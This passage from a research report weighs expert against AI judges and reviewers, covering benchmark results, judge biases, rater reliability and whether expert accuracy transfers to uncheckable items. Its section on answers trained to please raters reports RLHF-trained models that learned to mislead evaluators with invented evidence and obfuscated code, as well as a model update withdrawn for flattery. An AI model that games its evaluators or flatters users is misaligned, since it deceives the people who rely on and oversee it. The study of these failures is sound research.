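The ranges are wide partly because the instructions varied. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same tools with two different prompts. It found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee's report and 61% when given detailed instructions. They used AI systems to decide which comments on the unaltered papers were false. Comments about mathematics were judged false most often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

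In Litvak's benchmark, the best single system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The combined figure is less impressive given that the 11 systems in his ranking made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and nobody knows how many were wrong.

None of these benchmarks had human reviewers look for the same errors, so they can't show whether AI reviewers are better than people. GPT-5.5's 71% can't be directly compared with the about 30% of major errors that BMJ reviewers found, because the papers and errors were different. GPT-5.5 also made an average of 51 comments on each paper, while human reviewers may stop once they have enough to justify a verdict. A fair comparison would give AI and human reviewers the same altered and unaltered papers and the same limit on comments.

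*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the same papers from Nature-family journals, using assessments by 45 scientists. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with noticing that a paper had reported numbers in the wrong order, which made one number physiologically impossible. This shows that AI reviewers can find real errors in published work, but the scientists' verdicts are still expert opinions.

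### Graduate-level science questions

Leading models have scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond since late 2025. The expert validators' score of 65% is not directly comparable because it covers the full collection of questions, not just the Diamond subset.

The models' scores are evidence of how accurate the answer key is. If a quarter of the recorded answers were wrong, a model that worked out the right answers could score little more than 75%. Scores above 90% mean either that most of the key is right or that the models have learned its mistakes, which is possible because the questions are public.

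When models score almost perfectly, errors in the answer key can account for many of the answers still marked wrong. On the calculation test, the grader marked nine answers from Nusrat's four best models wrong. Four of these followed the official report on points that the test had misstated or left open. An expert who followed the report would have been marked wrong on those four too.

### Whether experts and models miss the same items

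If a model and an expert make different mistakes, a developer can use each to check the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a model's worth as a doctor's second reader depends on whether its mistakes differ from the doctor's.

Suppose an expert and a model each label 85% of pairs correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 26% of pairs and are both wrong on about 2%. Sending the disagreements to someone who always settles them correctly would raise accuracy to about 98%. If they share half their errors, they disagree on 15% of pairs and are both wrong on 7.5%, so the same procedure would raise accuracy only to 92.5%.

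The evidence suggests that experts and models often make different mistakes. On BrainBench, the correlation between how hard items were for people and for a model was only 0.15. Noise in the human scores may have lowered that figure, but the correlation between models was 0.75. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and Zhang, 2026) compared models with an expert at turning 49 ultrasound reports into structured data. The best model was better at dates and measurements, and the expert was better at negation and clinical terms.

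A panel of model judges is less useful than it looks because models tend to make the same mistakes. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed about 1 error in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed 7 out of 100.

### Missing information

All seven of those errors were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. He thinks a careful reviewer would have, but he didn't test any reviewers.

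*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in model judges of clinical notes. Its best set-ups caught between 25% and 37% of planted omissions, with false-alarm rates of 3% and 6%. The paper cites an earlier study in which doctors who couldn't see the source document caught only a quarter to a third of omissions. Omissions may be just as hard for experts, but no one seems to have tested experts and current models on the same ones.

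With samples, DeepSeek-R1 caught all 12 omissions in the radiology test. Unlike a missing warning in an answer about methotrexate, these omissions could leave a contradiction in the text. For example, a report might describe fluid in the sinuses and then conclude that the scan was normal, so a reader could find the problem by comparing the findings with the conclusion.

### Biases of model judges

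Model judges can also be affected by factors unrelated to accuracy. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on medical questions and found that the order of the answer options affected some of them, especially smaller models and Grok 4. A developer can show a judge every pair in both orders, as Wen and colleagues did, and have a person review any pair for which the judge's choice changes.

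Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Zubeldia and colleagues cite a 2024 paper whose title states that model evaluators "recognize and favor their own generations", and used a panel of judges from three companies. In Alharbi's study, one model both wrote reviews and judged whether reviews had found the planted errors. A person rechecked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 23 of 24 (96%) about the other model's reviews and 35 of 39 (90%) about its own. These counts are far too small to tell whether the difference reflects a bias.

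Some language-model judges score everything too generously. When Alharbi's two models saw only the text, they gave clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Human scores are not ground truth, but a judge that gives nearly the same score to everything does not help choose between two answers.

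Tests of model judges need the same check for length as tests of human raters. McAleese and colleagues found that longer criticisms were more likely both to mention the real bug and to include invented ones.

### Published answer keys

A model may have seen the answers during training. On MEDEC, o1-preview scored 73% on notes built from public exam questions and 58% on private hospital notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that familiarity with such material may explain the gap. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of the doctors did better on the private notes, so the two sets also differed in other ways.

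Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using new material. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers published after every model's training data ended. Nusrat generates test items from a secret key and can replace the whole set if it leaks. Litvak published the errors he had planted. He accepts that they are no longer useful as a test, because anyone can plant new ones in ten other papers.

Known mistakes in a published answer key can also reveal a leak. If a model repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers and independent experts rarely do, the model was probably exposed to the key.

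### Where experts still lead

In the radiology test with samples, the two senior radiologists found 15 of 16 wrongly inserted words or phrases (eight each), while DeepSeek-R1 found four of eight. People were also better at interpreting negation in Li and colleagues' ultrasound reports, and the programmers in OpenAI's test raised fewer false alarms. But the models they outperformed are now old or were small. In the legal studies, which scored everyone against a consensus, models already matched or beat the lawyers on most measures.

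Specialists may still have an advantage when checking a claim depends on knowing the literature. On astrophysics papers, the one system required to read the cited sources found 47% of the planted citation errors, while the others found at most 27%. Astrophysicists who knew the cited papers might do better, but Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test any.

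## Deciding whether accuracy on checkable items carries over to uncheckable ones

Nobody has an answer key for many of the judgments that developers buy. A lawyer may compare two litigation strategies, or a psychiatrist two replies to a suicidal user, and no document or later event will show which label was right. Developers who trust these labels are relying on an inference:

1. Experts are more accurate than non-experts on items that someone can check.
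2. The remaining items call on the same skill.
3. Raters work in the same way on both kinds of item.
4. Therefore experts are more accurate on the remaining items too.

The inference also requires that the uncheckable items have correct labels, even if nobody knows them yet, as with a drug's effects ten years from now. It therefore doesn't apply to choices that are purely a matter of taste.

Specialists' advantage on checkable items depends on the subject. They outscored non-specialists by 31 points on GPQA's science questions, but history professors judged websites much less well than fact-checkers did. A developer therefore has to measure the advantage in the subject it is buying labels for. Even a large advantage there is weak evidence of one on uncheckable items if judging those takes a different skill.

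### When experts can trust their intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose judgment was excellent. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

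Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Feedback can also mislead. A doctor in the early 20th century often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and confirmed it by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

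Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about expertise because they studied different tasks. Those who studied clinical psychologists found poor judgment, while those who studied physicists found good judgment. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists of professions, in which chess masters, accountants and livestock judges did well, and psychiatrists, court judges and stockbrokers did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is typical.

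The items a researcher can check are not a random sample, which is a serious problem for inferring experts' accuracy on the rest. A researcher can check an item when a clear result becomes available, and experts learn from clear results too. Experts therefore tend to have become good at the checkable items through practice, so their lead on these items may overstate their lead on uncheckable ones.

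Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, so their conclusions may apply less to a rater who has half an hour to work through a problem or consult a textbook. Non-experts have had no useful feedback either, so poor feedback should usually shrink the experts' lead towards zero. Experts would do worse than non-experts only if they had learned something false, as the typhoid doctor did.

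Experts' lead over non-experts could be larger on uncheckable items. Non-experts can often look up a checkable fact, but a search won't help them much with a question that has no published answer. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that the gap between experts and novices should be greatest on moderately structured problems and smallest at both extremes. In its experiment on a moderately structured problem, experts used fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than novices and made more accurate judgments. So a developer can't assume that the lead always shrinks as questions become harder to settle.

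### A dose, a lawsuit and a person in distress

The two conditions give different results for three tasks that a developer might send to specialists.

| Task | Do the cues predict the outcome? | What feedback do experts get? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a methotrexate dose | Yes, the disease determines the schedule | Quick and clear, from reference works and colleagues |
| Advising a client to settle or go to trial | Partly, since much depends on the judge, the witnesses and the other side | Slow, and only on the option the client took |
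| Replying to someone in distress | Weakly, since the rater sees a message and not the person | Reactions from their own patients, but rarely from strangers who read a written reply |

A pharmacist who does well on a test about methotrexate doses will probably do well on other doses, including ones the researcher never checked, because the skill is the same and the pharmacist doesn't need intuition to apply it.

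Lawyers get clear feedback on only some of their work. They find out quickly if they miss a filing deadline or misread a statute, but when they recommend a settlement, they never learn what a court would have awarded. A test built from deadlines and points of law would measure the skills they have improved through feedback. It would be weak evidence of whether they can tell which of two model answers contains the better strategy.

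Replies to people in distress are the hardest case. Psychiatrists see how their patients respond, but a rater knows almost nothing about the user. One psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues said that the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that raters have to imagine who is receiving it. Another pointed out that a reassuring reply could feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

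### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues measured how consistently psychiatrists judge such replies. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three certified psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes. They then separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model wrote it.

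The ratings were very inconsistent. The usual measure of consistency is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI to 0.295 for how well it reflected what the user had said. Under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues follow, anything below 0.40 is poor.

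The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD. Individual ratings differed from the average of the three by about 0.60 points on the first and 0.46 on the second. The difference is modest and its margin of error is wide (0.02 to 0.26 points), but it is a concern for a developer who most needs reliable labels on the dangerous messages.

The psychiatrists scored replies differently on making the limits of an AI clear because they disagreed about what to require of a reply. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In the interview, this psychiatrist explained that a high score required the reply to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which few did. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Anyone can check whether a reply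 contains the reminder, so applying the strict rule takes no psychiatric training.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than error. Their evidence is weaker for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves, and people's explanations of their own judgments can be unreliable. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to describe their criteria. They then gave these descriptions to a small language model that already had the experts' backgrounds. Its predictions of the scores got worse for seven experts and better for only one. The method may be at fault, but Lin and colleagues also suspect that experts judge partly by knowledge they can't put into words,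 and that some of the stated criteria were rationalisations.

### What low agreement rules out

Disagreement limits how accurate a group of raters can be. Suppose two raters choose different answers in 40% of pairs, and every pair has a correct label. Exactly one of them is right each time they differ, so their average accuracy must be between 20% and 80%. In general, if two raters disagree on a share d of pairs, their average accuracy lies between d/2 and 1 − d/2.

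Agreement between raters also limits how accurate ordinary preference data can be. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers report reliability, notes that 40 contractors who ranked model answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72–77% of the time. If every choice had a correct label, their average accuracy was at most 86–89%.

The psychiatrists' low ICC therefore shows that the three were not all precise judges of the same thing. One may have been right and the others wrong, or each may have accurately applied a different standard. The result also doesn't show whether psychiatrists judge these replies better than other people, since Jafari and colleagues tested no non-experts.

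Two features of the measure could also make the psychiatrists look less consistent than their preference labels would be. The version of ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but a rater who marks every reply one point lower still ranks the same reply first. Agreement scores also fall when the items are very similar. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports scores below zero for some models whose behaviour hardly varied, even though its four raters agreed most on those models. Across all models, the raters were consistent on a defined feature, how far the model had recognised the delusion (ICC 0.82), and less consistent on how it interpreted the delusion (0.51). Clearer definitions may therefore make raters more consistent, even in mental health.

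Averaging helps as well. If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The psychiatrists' overall ratings had an ICC of 0.269 for one psychiatrist, which gives 0.525 for the average of three. It would take nine psychiatrists to pass 0.75, which the same guidelines call excellent, and 32 to pass it for ratings of how well a response made the limits of an AI clear. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 15 experts who rated simulated counselling. Their overall ratings had an ICC of 0.25 for one expert and 0.84 for the average, though no transcript had ratings from all 15.

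An average of expert labels can be stable and still be wrong. If the experts hold different standards, the average also depends on how many experts with each standard the developer happened to hire. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Researchers could check the neonatal nurses' hunches against blood tests, which is how they know the hunches were good.

### Raters who fall back on how an answer sounds

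The inference also assumes that raters work the same way on both kinds of item, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A rater who can look up a dose may do so, but has to rely on something else when there is nothing to look up.

Kahneman and Klein describe how people often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, without noticing. Told that a student named Julie could read fluently at age four, people guess that her university grades are as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Likewise, a rater who can't tell whether a legal strategy would work may instead judge whether it sounds like something a good lawyer would write. Raters can feel sure and still make this mistake, because confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even if that information is poor.

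Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed that tone can strongly affect raters. They had models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides in several styles, and paid crowdworkers to mark errors. They themselves also checked 300 of the outputs, about 60 in each of five styles.

| Style | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
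|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught roughly half of the errors in the cautious outputs, a fifth in the ordinary ones and less than a tenth in the assertive ones. These shares are approximate because the crowdworkers rated more outputs than the researchers checked. The crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the assertive outputs, although those outputs may have contained more.

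Tone seems to have swayed the crowdworkers even though they could have checked these errors, since their instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia. Tone may matter more when raters can't look things up. But these raters weren't specialists, who might resist a confident tone better in their own subject. A researcher can test this by writing the same claims in an assertive and a cautious style, showing each version to different experts, and comparing how many errors they catch.

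### Answers trained to please raters

The answers can change as well as the raters. Developers use preference labels to train models to give answers that raters like, so a model may learn to exploit whatever the raters fail to check. If it does, experts' accuracy on earlier answers will overstate their accuracy on newer ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. Those judging programs could run the code. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

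| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the models were barely more often correct. The evaluators worked at least as long as before, using their full three minutes on the stories both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests the evaluators tried.

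Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

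Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two story experiments. They used a newer model, prompted it to reason step by step before answering, and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling. This suggests the other changes mattered too, but they didn't test the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning separately. They also didn't repeat the tests with people. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, which they didn't repair.

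The original team replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans"*. They argue that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that hiding the story was realistic because people with little time can't check a long document either.

The original finding that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models is still valid. But the size of the increase is weak evidence of what happens when a developer trains a model properly on checkable questions. The experiment may be better evidence about uncheckable ones. A reward model that isn't given the story is in much the same position as one trained on labels from raters who had no way to tell which answer was right, because in both cases training can only reward answers for sounding right.

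*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. It also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Chandna and colleagues accept that products have learned to mislead people but attribute this to training on users' reactions, which they distinguish from training on paid raters' labels.

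None of these experiments compared experts with non-experts, so they can't show whose accuracy would fall further. A developer should repeat its tests on answers from each new model and include answers that the reward model scored highly, because those are the most likely to contain persuasive errors.

### Designs that test transfer

A researcher can test whether accuracy carries over by having raters label items that nobody can check at the time but that a later result settles. The lawyer, for example, could compare two model answers that predict different rulings in a pending appeal. The specialists who tried to pick the better of two research ideas took this kind of test and were right only 49% of the time. But they weren't also tested on settled questions in the same field, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy on settled questions predicts accuracy on open ones.

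To test whether accuracy carries over, a researcher needs the same experts and non-experts to label both checkable and uncheckable items, and can then compare the experts' lead on settled questions with their lead on questions that were still open when they were labeled. A lead of 15 points on the settled questions and 12 on the open ones would support the inference, while a drop from 15 points to 1 would count heavily against it.

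The researcher can also check whether the raters who do best on settled questions do best on open ones. Short tests understate this relationship because luck affects both scores. With 40 items of each kind and the spread of ability assumed in the earlier hiring example, only about 59% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between raters, so the scores would correlate at about 0.59 even if the two skills were identical. If the true correlation were 0.5, the scores would correlate at about 0.3, and detecting that reliably would take nearly 90 raters. Finding no correlation in a small panel is therefore only weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated.

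When researchers can't wait for results, they can use checkable items that resemble the uncheckable ones as closely as possible. For example, they could take decided cases that few people know, remove the names, and ask raters which of two strategies was more likely to succeed. The answers should match those for the uncheckable items in length, tone and detail, and raters should be unable to look up the outcome. If raters can easily tell which items have known answers, the match has failed, because they may work differently on those items.

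A simpler version sorts known-answer items by how long a careful person needs to check them. Suppose the experts lead by 18 points on items that take a minute to check, 12 points on those that take half an hour, and 5 points on those that take a day. Extending that trend to uncheckable items is a guess, but a better one than applying the overall average. If the lead instead grows with checking time, the developer has some reason to think that experts are even more useful on uncheckable items.

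A developer could partly test replies to people in distress by tracking what users do next, such as whether they contact a service the reply recommended. The developer could randomly choose which of two replies to show, but only if clinicians consider both safe. This would measure one effect of the reply, but experts would still have to judge its tone and caution. For those judgments, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start labeling, so the developer can see which standard each label reflects.

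### Putting limits on the overall lead

Until someone has run such a test, a developer can still work out what its measurements imply under different assumptions. If a share s of the items is checkable, the experts' overall lead is

overall lead = s × lead on checkable items + (1 − s) × lead on the rest

Suppose 30% of the items are checkable and experts lead by 15 points on those. The developer thinks the experts' lead on the rest is between −5 and +15 points. Their overall lead would then be between 1 point (0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 5) and 15 points (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 15).

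That range depends mostly on the limits the developer chose for the experts' lead on uncheckable items. The lower limit of −5 points allows for a mistaken professional habit, such as reaching for an antihistamine first in anaphylaxis. The upper limit of +15 assumes that the lead is no larger on uncheckable items than on checkable ones. If non-experts had been relying on web search to keep up on the checkable items, the experts' lead on the rest might be 25 points, and the top of the overall range would rise to 22. With no assumptions about the uncheckable items, the overall lead could be anywhere from −65.5 to +74.5 points.

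With about 130 independent labels from each group, the measured 15-point lead also has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Including this error widens the range from 1 to 15 points to −2 to 18 points.

| What the developer knows | Lowest overall lead | Highest overall lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of items checkable, lead of exactly 15 on those | 1 | 15 |
| The same, but the lead is between 5 and 25 | −2 | 18 |
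| 60% of items checkable, lead of exactly 15 | 7 | 15 |
| 30% checkable, and a transfer test puts the lead on the rest between 0 and 10 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

The calculation should exclude items with no correct label. If 20 of every 100 items are purely matters of taste, the 30 checkable items make up 37.5% of the remaining 80, and the original range becomes 2.5 to 15 points.

A developer can also use the formula to work out how large a lead on uncheckable items would justify the cost of specialists. If specialists are worth their pay only when their overall lead is at least 5 points, and the checkable items contribute 4.5 of those points, then their lead on the uncheckable items must average at least 0.7 points. That is a slight lead, but a test confined to checkable items can't establish it.
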